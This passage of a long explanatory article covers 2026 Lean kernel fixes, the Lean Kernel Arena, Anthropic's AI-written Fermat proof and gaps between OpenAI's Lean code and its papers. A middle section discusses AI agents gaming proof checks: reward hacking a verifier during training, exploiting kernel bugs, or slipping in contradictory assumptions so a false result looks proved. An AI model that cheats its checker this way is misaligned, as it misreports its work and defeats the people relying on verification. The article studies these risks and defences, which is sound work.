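Users could get the three fixes in Lean 4.33.1, a patch release dated 21 August. Lean's release notes (2026) for that version list all three and urge everyone on 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade. De Moura published a second postmortem, on the whole bug hunt, three days later. The notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September, present the same fixes as highlights of that release.

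The Trail of Bits screenshot also shows version 4.33.1, so the copy of Lean that put blue check marks beside the false Fermat proof already had the repaired kernel. It lacked the two fixes for the string function, whose bug Trail of Bits staff found while using GPT-5.6. The screenshot therefore shows a separate problem from the summer's kernel bugs.

### Hardening the kernel

The developers also added checks that don't correspond to any known exploit. The most relevant, #14808, covers recursors. Before August, the kernel generated a recursor and installed it without checking it again. Now it checks the recursor's type, and checks that each computation rule returns a value of the type specified there.

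The new check has to confirm that the rule's result has the expected type, not just a valid one. Suppose the rule for natural numbers passes n to the user's function but leaves out the value for n. The result is a function that still needs its second input, which is a valid object in Lean but has the wrong type. The check should catch a mismatch like this whatever caused it, so a future bug in the equality test would be harder to exploit in the same way.

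Another change, #14631, makes the official kernel compare the record names in projections. Nanoda had accepted the Collatz proof because it didn't check such a name, but the official kernel had no known exploit of this kind. The developers also made the kernel explicitly check more of its own assumptions and check the types of temporary assumptions earlier.

The kernel no longer computes natural numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, which is enough for over 300 million decimal digits. Previously, a short proof could make it use huge amounts of time and memory on a single number. Users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

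Lean also now requires GMP 6.3.0 or later, a C library for whole numbers too big for a processor to handle directly. Earlier versions contain bugs that can lead Lean to accept wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2, inherited from an old set of packages chosen for compatibility. Anyone who builds Lean from source with an older GMP gets an error, unless they override it or use Lean's own code for large numbers.

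It would be easy to overlook this change among the others, but it affects how much code a user has to trust.

Even an ordinary proof, with the three standard axioms and no native evaluation, could depend on GMP, a C library from outside the Lean project. The notes don't describe a false proof that used a GMP bug, and a checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such a proof.

Since version 4.35.0, users can also run the official kernel with a memory allocator that stops the program when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this replaces "a silently wrong answer" with a visible failure. This is a sensible response to the counter bug, because nobody can expect to find every memory fault in a runtime of that size. The command `lake check --paranoid` includes the kernel with this allocator along with the external checkers.

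The developers want a simpler kernel in the longer term. Arthur Adjedj, who spotted the gap in the Collatz fix, is working through a renovation plan, and Breitner reviews his changes. Simpler rules would leave fewer places for bugs and make it easier for others to write a checker.

### The Kernel Arena

The developers also added the Collatz exploit and Adjedj's related example to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same collection of exported proofs. Each checker should accept the valid proofs and reject the invalid ones. Breitner had set up the arena in January 2026, before any of these bugs came to light.

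*Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the arena had five checkers by late February: the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, an unfinished checker in Python and a deliberately simple one that Breitner had written himself. He offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in his checker. He had also written a series of small tests for people building a checker step by step, and these had already exposed problems in lean4lean and nanoda.

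It can be hard to decide what a checker should do, as one early disagreement showed. Nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions, while the official kernel and lean4lean rejected them. James Hanson asked whether this mattered, since the difference between a theorem and a definition is nearly cosmetic at that level. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove False, but he thought the checkers should match the official kernel because he had little else to use as a specification. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, added the missing check within half an hour.

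That worked well for a harmless detail, but it is a weakness of the arena in general. If the official kernel serves as the specification, a checker's author may take the kernel's mistakes for rules and copy them. Breitner himself raised this problem in February, when he asked whether external checkers should reproduce every corner case of the official kernel.

A good score in the arena is also only limited evidence that a checker is sound. In February, Breitner wrote that the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda could all pass its tests, though not all at the same time because of version differences. By the end of August, people had found soundness bugs in all three. The tests are good at catching known bugs that return or appear in a new checker, but someone has to find each bug before it can become a test.

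The arena covers only the checking of exported proofs. Jason Rute suggested a version that would also test comparator and similar tools against tricks such as hidden axioms or attempts to change files on the computer. Breitner preferred that the arena test only whether a given file contains a good proof. By December the arena had 36 checkers.

### Would an AI exploit a bug without being asked?

Hulin and Selsam used AI to look for bugs. Whether an agent told to prove a theorem would look for a bug instead is a separate question. Xena's November post lists the fear that it would among the reasons some people give for dismissing Lean proofs altogether.

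On 3 December, Breitner called the concern theoretical. He had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He didn't name any, but Kumar's Collatz proof may be one.

Breitner is well placed to judge because he reviews kernel fixes and runs the arena. But he may not hear about exploits that arise when AI companies train models on Lean problems in private, and he can't report a successful exploit that nobody noticed.

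Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, thinks a model may already have exploited a Lean bug during training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task. If success means that Lean accepts the proof, a false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a real one. Models trained this way often find shortcuts that their trainers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Max says it's unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs on purpose or discovered some of them because a model had exploited them during training.

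The Lean developers' accounts suggest that the search was deliberate. De Moura says the first batch of bugs came from a cybersecurity system that Selsam used to help the developers, and the notes for 4.34.0 attribute the three later bugs to "AI adversarial testing". A model's cheating may still have given someone at OpenAI the idea, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The evidence for simpler kinds of cheating is better. In December 2025, Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that AI systems sometimes exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable when it isn't. He said this had been rare so far. He thought the methods could range from a sophisticated exploit of a true soundness bug to something as simple as placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. For example, a file might introduce a natural number n and assume that n is less than 0. No such number exists, so anything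 follows from the assumption. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because it establishes only that the theorem holds if n is less than 0.

An agent that cheats would probably try something like this first, since it takes far less skill than finding a flaw in the kernel. Comparator should catch it, because the theorem with the extra assumption no longer matches the one in the challenge file. But if training or checking blocks all the easy tricks, a kernel bug becomes more attractive.

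Max and his co-author Thomas expect that some sufficiently capable model will cheat. They disagree about whether experts would notice, and have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean users examine and discuss it, and the flaw still takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

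They write that such an outcome would be a sign of serious misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. But the terms of the bet don't require misalignment. Max would still win if a person asked a model for an exploit and published the result, and an honest mistake in the statement of a theorem could count too.

Max bets on the AI because he expects models to improve quickly and has learned from his work in security that no system is completely safe. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip. Thomas thinks a false proof would be hard to hide from people who can inspect it in many ways. Even if it passes comparator, experts still have the exported file, which contains definitions and proofs but no executable code. They can examine it in a fresh copy of Lean without giving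 the attacker another chance to interfere.

The Collatz proof offers some support to both of them. Reviewers could tell that it was cheating, but Gopinathan's bug report came three days after its publication. It was also a fairly easy case, because people had good reason to suspect a surprise answer to a famous problem.

Thomas is more worried about the amount of code. He thinks a short exploit would be easy to spot in a short Lean file, which people can audit by hand. But AI systems can produce 100 million lines of code, and the same exploit could be anywhere in them.

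## Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

On 4 September 2026, five days before the Trail of Bits post, Anthropic announced the genuine proof that Trail of Bits joked about. AI agents wrote nearly all of its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Its length justifies Thomas's worry, because nobody could audit that much code by hand. Lean accepted both this proof and the false one, so readers need another way to tell them apart.

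Andrew Wiles presented the first version of his proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on it for a year, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, before they fixed it. The version Wiles published in 1995 was 129 pages long and relied on many earlier results, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026).

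A decade later, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing the proof, or rewriting it so that a computer can check it. Kevin Buzzard has led a community effort to do this in Lean since 2024. *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's guide from Imperial College London, compares the job to explaining the proof to Diophantus, an ancient Greek mathematician who would have understood the theorem but would first have needed to learn about zero.

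### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also runs a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get. The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

Peng then switched to Prove2Me, a platform he and his collaborators at Columbia had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes the main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent that wants to prove A can post two simpler statements, B and C, and prove A assuming they hold. Other agents can work on B and C at the same time or split them up further. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.

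The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other mathematics or Lean. Peng occasionally sent instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization. The failed attempts also supplied about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate.

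Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent objected to a lemma that Claude had already approved. Claude had cancelled a factor where that isn't allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both give 6, so cancelling the 2 would wrongly make 3 equal to 9. A false lemma like this wastes time, but it shouldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean should reject any proof of it.

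According to Anthropic, the run produced about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price. The figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't pay its own list price.

### From a counterexample to a contradiction

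Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The argument assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution and derives a contradiction.

A proof only needs to cover the exponent 4, which Fermat settled himself, and odd prime exponents. For example, a solution with exponent 34 gives a solution with exponent 17, because a³⁴ = (a²)¹⁷. Claude's main argument works for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof had already covered the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

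Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for one of the remaining primes p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called a Frey curve. Wiles showed that curves of this type are modular.

A simpler curve, y² + y = x³ − x², shows what this means. Count its solutions using only remainders after division by 3. There are four, and every elliptic curve has one extra "point at infinity", which makes five. Subtracting 5 from 3 + 1 gives −1. Division by 2 also gives five points, and 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. Mathematicians have a quite different way to construct the series

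q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …

in which q² has the coefficient −2 and q³ has the coefficient −1. The match continues for all other primes, apart from 11, where the curve degenerates. The series comes from a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry, and a curve whose counts match such a form is modular.

To prove that the Frey curve is modular, Wiles started with the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which provides a form whose coefficients match the curve's counts up to multiples of 3. A modularity lifting theorem then turns this partial match into an exact one. Where the prime 3 didn't work, he used 5 instead.

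Each form also has a level, a whole number that is 11 for the series above. Ken Ribet showed how to lower the level by removing certain primes from it, though the match then holds only up to multiples of p. His method removes a prime if the number of times it divides the curve's discriminant is a multiple of p. The discriminant of the Frey curve is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the method removes all the odd primes and leaves level 2. Using this step first requires a theorem of Barry Mazur to rule out a degenerate case.

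But no nonzero form of the required kind has level 2. The form therefore can't exist, and neither can the solution to Fermat's equation.

### Why it isn't the same trick

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at about 10 pm on 17 August, but this didn't yet mean that Lean had checked the whole proof. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements that proof relies on. If someone proved A from B and B from A, both proofs would pass even though neither statement had been established. A Claude agent warned colleagues about this that evening. It wrote that until a separate check came back clean, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

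| Check | Who ran it | What it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside Prove2Me | Anthropic | Each proof works, given the statements it relies on |
| Building everything as one Lean project | Anthropic and Buzzard | The proof uses only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`, and Mathlib's own statement of the theorem follows from it |
| comparator | Anthropic and Buzzard | The theorem matches a separate reference file, and Lean's kernel accepts the whole proof again |
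| nanoda, with small patches for speed | Anthropic | An independently written kernel accepts everything too |

Anthropic counts comparator and nanoda as two independent checkers. This slightly overstates their independence, because comparator rechecked the proof with Lean's own kernel, and nanoda was the only other kernel used. The patches to nanoda are public, and Anthropic reports that they don't change its rules for accepting a proof.

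The statement is easy to check by eye. It is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers n ≥ 3 and a, b, c > 0. Allowing a, b or c to be zero would make it false. The statement uses no definitions of elliptic curves or modular forms.

The list of axioms rules out the string trick, because the build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms. A kernel bug is harder to rule out, since the Collatz "disproof" also had a clean list. Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, so the checks on the released files probably used 4.33. The Collatz bug was in 4.30 but not in 4.33, so a proof that relied on it would have stopped compiling after the move.

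Version 4.33.1 fixed three more kernel bugs, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the checks used 4.33.0 or 4.33.1. Even with 4.33.0, nanoda would have protected against all of them except #14807.

An agent that could prove False could derive Fermat's Last Theorem directly from it and wouldn't need 29,511 theorems. A more realistic worry is that the agents did most of the work honestly and then used a bug to finish a lemma that was too hard. Exploiting any of the known kernel bugs would have required deliberately constructed input, which a person can look for.

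### Buzzard compiles the proof

Before the announcement, Anthropic emailed Buzzard to ask him to examine the code. He first saw the email at a music festival with poor reception and thought the sender was a crank. When he later tried to compile the proof in a sandbox, he quickly ran out of memory.

Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that he had told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

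Buzzard also ran comparator and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out". On the machine he used, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Claude reported that a clean build on similar hardware took 5 hours and 52 minutes. Few mathematicians have such a computer, and Buzzard had to use one that Anthropic supplied. But the code is public, so anyone who can rent a large enough machine can repeat the test without Anthropic's help.

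Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web, he asked an AI agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, and he inspected them all. They only defined a tactic for convenience. He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problems in the version used for this proof.

The search was useful because it reduced 13 million lines to an amount a person could read. It could still have missed an exploit, since Buzzard had to trust the agent to find all the relevant lines, and tactics inside a proof can also run code. But together with nanoda's acceptance of the proof, the search makes a hidden exploit seem implausible. Buzzard thought a hack was extremely unlikely because the files were clearly developing the mathematics that the proof needs.

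### Do the intermediate theorems match the papers?

A different concern is whether Claude formalized the argument in the published papers or something that only resembles it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected results in one fixed version of the code with their sources. For each result, an AI agent listed the differences between the paper and the Lean code. A second agent then challenged the list and looked for anything the first had missed.

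One difference is the definition of "modular". Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define it geometrically. One of their equivalent conditions is that there is a suitable map to the curve from another curve, X₀(N), which mathematicians build from the theory of modular forms. Claude's definition instead requires the curve's counts to match the coefficients of a modular form, as in the example with y² + y = x³ − x². Getting from the matching numbers to the map requires a further theorem, which Asher didn't find in the code.

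The code also simplifies the part of the argument that leads to level 2. There, the paper compares two Galois representations, which record how certain symmetries of numbers act on the points of a curve, and its definition requires them to be the same. Claude's version covers only Frey curves and requires the coefficients and the counts to agree up to an error that the prime p controls. Again, Asher couldn't find a Lean proof that connects this version with the paper's definition.

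Neither difference affects Fermat's Last Theorem. If Claude's definition had been so loose that every elliptic curve counted as modular, it would have been easy to prove that the Frey curve is modular, but the next step, deriving a contradiction from that fact, would have failed. If the definition had been too strict, Claude would have got stuck earlier, when proving that the Frey curve is modular. The kernel checked that the whole proof is valid under the definitions in the code, and those definitions don't appear in the final statement.

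The code contains theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but these are special cases that are just strong enough for this proof. This matters to someone who wants to use the intermediate results, and the documentation warns people not to cite any of them as a formalization of the general theorem.

Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the code. AI agents made the comparisons and covered only a selection of results, so there may well be other differences.

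### What mathematicians gain from it

Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from the formalization about whether the theorem is true. He was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, Claude faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

Buzzard is much more excited about what the proof suggests for other mathematics. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, mathematicians may soon be able to check new research as they write it. Buzzard expects this to make refereeing far less painful. Papers in his field sometimes assume results that are "known to the experts", and a formalization would show exactly what they assume. He also worries that there are gaps in the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures in number theory, and hopes that machines can be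 used to check whether there are.

A smaller experiment suggests that such work doesn't always require a huge budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. According to Anthropic, the formalization took three days.

Buzzard still has most of his own project to do. He has about £1 million from a British research funder for five years of work, and he had promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s. Claude went further and proved those results too. But Buzzard also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. Claude formalized the older proof, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

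Mathlib can't adopt Claude's code as it is. When Anthropic asked Claude why, Claude listed many problems. The published files have no comments, and more than 900 of them exceed Mathlib's length limit. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The code is also fragile. Updating it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

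Even tidier code would have to wait for review. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, said that the library doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, and that its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of it is poor. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Claude suggested that people could still write new versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib, such as modular curves and Galois representations, using its files as a worked reference.

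## OpenAI's mathematics papers and the question of what was proved

Anthropic's Fermat proof had a one-line statement that anyone could compare with the theorem they knew. A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and for many of these it is much harder to tell what Lean has checked. Readers can misunderstand what a proof establishes even when Lean correctly accepts it.

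An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, reports the company's warning that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

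Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They considered this normal for frontier mathematics. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code.

### How much of the release did Lean check?

In his November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. He also counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. He doesn't explain how the two counts fit together. Papers and theorems needn't match one to one, since OpenAI often wrote several papers about the same problem.

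Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem, only that certain code went with certain papers. His impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete and included whatever it had.

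*OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge beside each group of papers that has a formalization in the repository. The badge doesn't show which theorem the formalization proves, so readers can easily take it to mean more than OpenAI claimed.

Paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, shows how much this can matter. The conjecture dates from 1960 and belongs to commutative algebra. It concerns rings, systems in which one can add, subtract and multiply. Some rings describe a geometric shape near one of its points, and a whole number called the multiplicity measures how irregular the shape is there. A smooth point has multiplicity 1. The curve y² = x³ comes to a sharp tip at (0, 0), where the multiplicity is 2. Christer Lech conjectured, roughly, that if one such ring extends another in a well-behaved way that algebraists call flat, the multiplicity can't go down.

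OpenAI claims in its paper to prove this for every dimension and every kind of ring the conjecture covers. The main theorem in the Lean code, however, is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this result "already an impressive achievement", but it isn't Lech's conjecture. Someone who knew only that the paper came with working Lean code would naturally assume Lean had checked the solution to a 66-year-old problem.

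The Lean file is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`, so OpenAI presumably meant people to run comparator on it. Comparator would confirm that the proof matches the challenge file, but the challenge file states the corollary.

Another well-known example may be OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis, an idea that connects topology with category theory. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that the code for this document probably doesn't state its main theorem either.

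### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

His example of a mismatch is the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

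```
def CarelessFermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is the natural numbers, including 0. Lean compiles this false statement but would reject any proof of it, so anyone trying to prove it would soon find the mistake.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone stated the theorem for positive a, b and c but accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4. Fermat himself could prove that version. Lean and every other kernel would accept the proof, and its list of axioms would show nothing suspicious. The corollary in the code for Lech's conjecture can pass all the automatic checks for the same reason.

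Compiling the code can take a very large computer, as Buzzard found with the Fermat proof. A sandbox is also needed, because AI-generated code could in theory delete a user's files. Comparator can then check that the code proves the theorem as stated, and running several independently written kernels guards against bugs like those of the summer.

A computer can therefore do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but someone still has to decide whether the statement means what the paper claims. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages are written by AI, describes applying the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

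Buzzard wrote that people hadn't yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail, and nothing prevented anyone from doing them.

### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually judge a short statement quickly if it uses definitions that other people have already checked. One of OpenAI's most important papers proves that the Riemann zeta function is never 0 at points with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November. The paper is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is hard to misunderstand because, according to Leech and colleagues, it takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function.

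In other areas, Mathlib doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In November, someone proposed adding a statement of it to Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean, and that statement depended on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A mistake in any definition in that code could change the statement's meaning.

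Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which is the Monster.

The Lean statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines of the library's code. About 5,600 of those lines matter for the statement because they contain the definitions it uses. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib, so readers can't rely on human-reviewed definitions of them. If the Monster appears in the statement, it is whatever group the library defines under that name. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked these definitions.

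He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense, though it sounds circular. If the library's definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Lean should reject any proof of it.

But this evidence doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem easier to prove. If a definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true and easy to prove. An extra group on the list might also go unnoticed. A conjecture with no proof yet, like the proposed Hodge statement, lacks even this evidence.

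### Does the Navier–Stokes proof match the paper?

A month before the large release, OpenAI had faced questions about what it had proved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among theorems that now have a formal proof.

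There was some dispute about whether this was the right theorem. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole", presumably the outside force that the official problem allows. Lean can't settle that dispute, because checking a proof doesn't show which version of the problem mathematicians care about.

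Researchers had also begun to use Lean as a kind of time stamp. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that they can now claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. One commenter thought an error was more likely to come from a wrongly coded statement than from a bug in Lean, but presumed that people had carefully checked the Navier–Stokes statement by then.

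Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, but say that the Lean proof isn't a faithful translation of OpenAI's written proof and so doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

Lean can accept the formal version of a proof even when the original argument is wrong. In a small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked for a Lean version of the argument, the model returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which confirmed the statement but hid the error in the original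 argument.

The same thing can happen whenever an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem but does not check the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the system has to work around the mistake to get its code accepted.

The researchers' first example from OpenAI's proof is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and has average value 0. An operation N differentiates F along a fixed slanted line, and N⁻¹ reverses this. According to the paper, the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m. The closest Lean theorem needs one more derivative of F, up to order m + 5.

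Writing F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency of size k, shows where the difference comes from. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the result removes m of these powers, and N⁻¹ can remove one more, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so their total contribution is about 1/k². The sum over all k is therefore finite, as the lemma requires. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with 1/k⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

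This calculation suggests that the paper's stronger bound holds and that the Lean proof was just less efficient. Since F is smooth, it has derivatives of every order.

In the other, more substantial example, the Lean proof uses a different bound from the paper. One step in the paper shows that two solutions of the same problem must be equal by bounding an integral involving pressure in terms of the size of their difference. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

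The arguments also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a special case that is easier to prove. That may have been a sensible choice for a system that had to prove everything in Lean, but it means Lean never checked this step of the paper as written.

The researchers think there are probably more mismatches, but say confirming each one by hand takes a lot of time. AI can help find them. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

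### What the mismatch changes

If the Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes result is right and the proof passes the other checks, the theorem is proved, whether or not the Lean proof follows the paper. Similarly, a mistake in one proof of Pythagoras's theorem doesn't affect the other proofs.

OpenAI described its Lean code as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. This description is wrong if "results" means every numbered lemma, but the examples from Bastounis and colleagues don't contradict it if the word means the main theorems. They are right to warn that readers could think every numbered lemma was formalized.

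They go too far in suggesting that this kind of check may offer no confidence at all in the written argument. The Lean proof shows that the paper's conclusion is true, which rules out the worst possible error. If the proof also follows the paper's general plan, as the examples suggest, it provides some evidence that the plan works, but it doesn't show that each lemma in the paper is correct.

This mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or use one of its lemmas, because they can't cite Lean for a bound that Lean never checked. Asher found similar mismatches in Anthropic's Fermat proof, but mathematicians had studied Wiles's argument for three decades before Claude formalized it. OpenAI's paper was new, so readers had no comparable reason to trust its details.

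One possible solution is to have AI translate the Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check the translation too, and compare it with the original paper. But only people who want to know whether the original paper was right need that comparison. For those who just want a readable proof, a new paper based on the Lean code could replace the old one, though it would still need a referee.

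### Can a machine always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook that lists equations in whole numbers. For one equation, the author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in its other unknowns. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

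The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. The equation x + y − n = 0, for example, has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no such N.

A Lean translation can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. N is then 0 and r is 1, so Lean accepts the identity. The result is a true theorem about the number 1, although the original sentence was about a number that doesn't exist.

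A faithful translator would have to reject this sentence. To decide when to reject, it would have to determine whether N exists. By the theorem, no program can always do this if the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n.

The proof uses a known connection between equations and computer programs. For any program, one can construct an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No program can solve the halting problem in general, which asks whether a given program stops on a particular input, and deciding whether N exists is harder still. Bastounis and colleagues then construct even harder versions, with no upper limit on the difficulty. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

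The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every text, but not one that sometimes gives up. A cautious translator could require a Lean proof that N exists before using N, and decline the sentence if it found no proof. It would reject some sentences that make sense, but it wouldn't make this mistake. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any actual translation, such as OpenAI's, is faithful.

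Translation has gone badly in practice, and that is a better reason to worry. In May 2026, a group at Meta reported that AI had formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks, producing about 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalization, the use of AI to turn written mathematics into formal proofs.

Lean users who read the code were much less impressed, according to Bastounis and colleagues. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and he couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at a book on algebraic geometry and found that the project had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib.

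Meta's group had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but had mostly left this to other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues argue that mistranslations would be especially harmful in Mathlib, because a single one could make later results invalid. That isn't quite right. Anything proved from a true statement is still true in Lean, but later theorems would no longer mean what their names suggest.

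## Verified checkers and the check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

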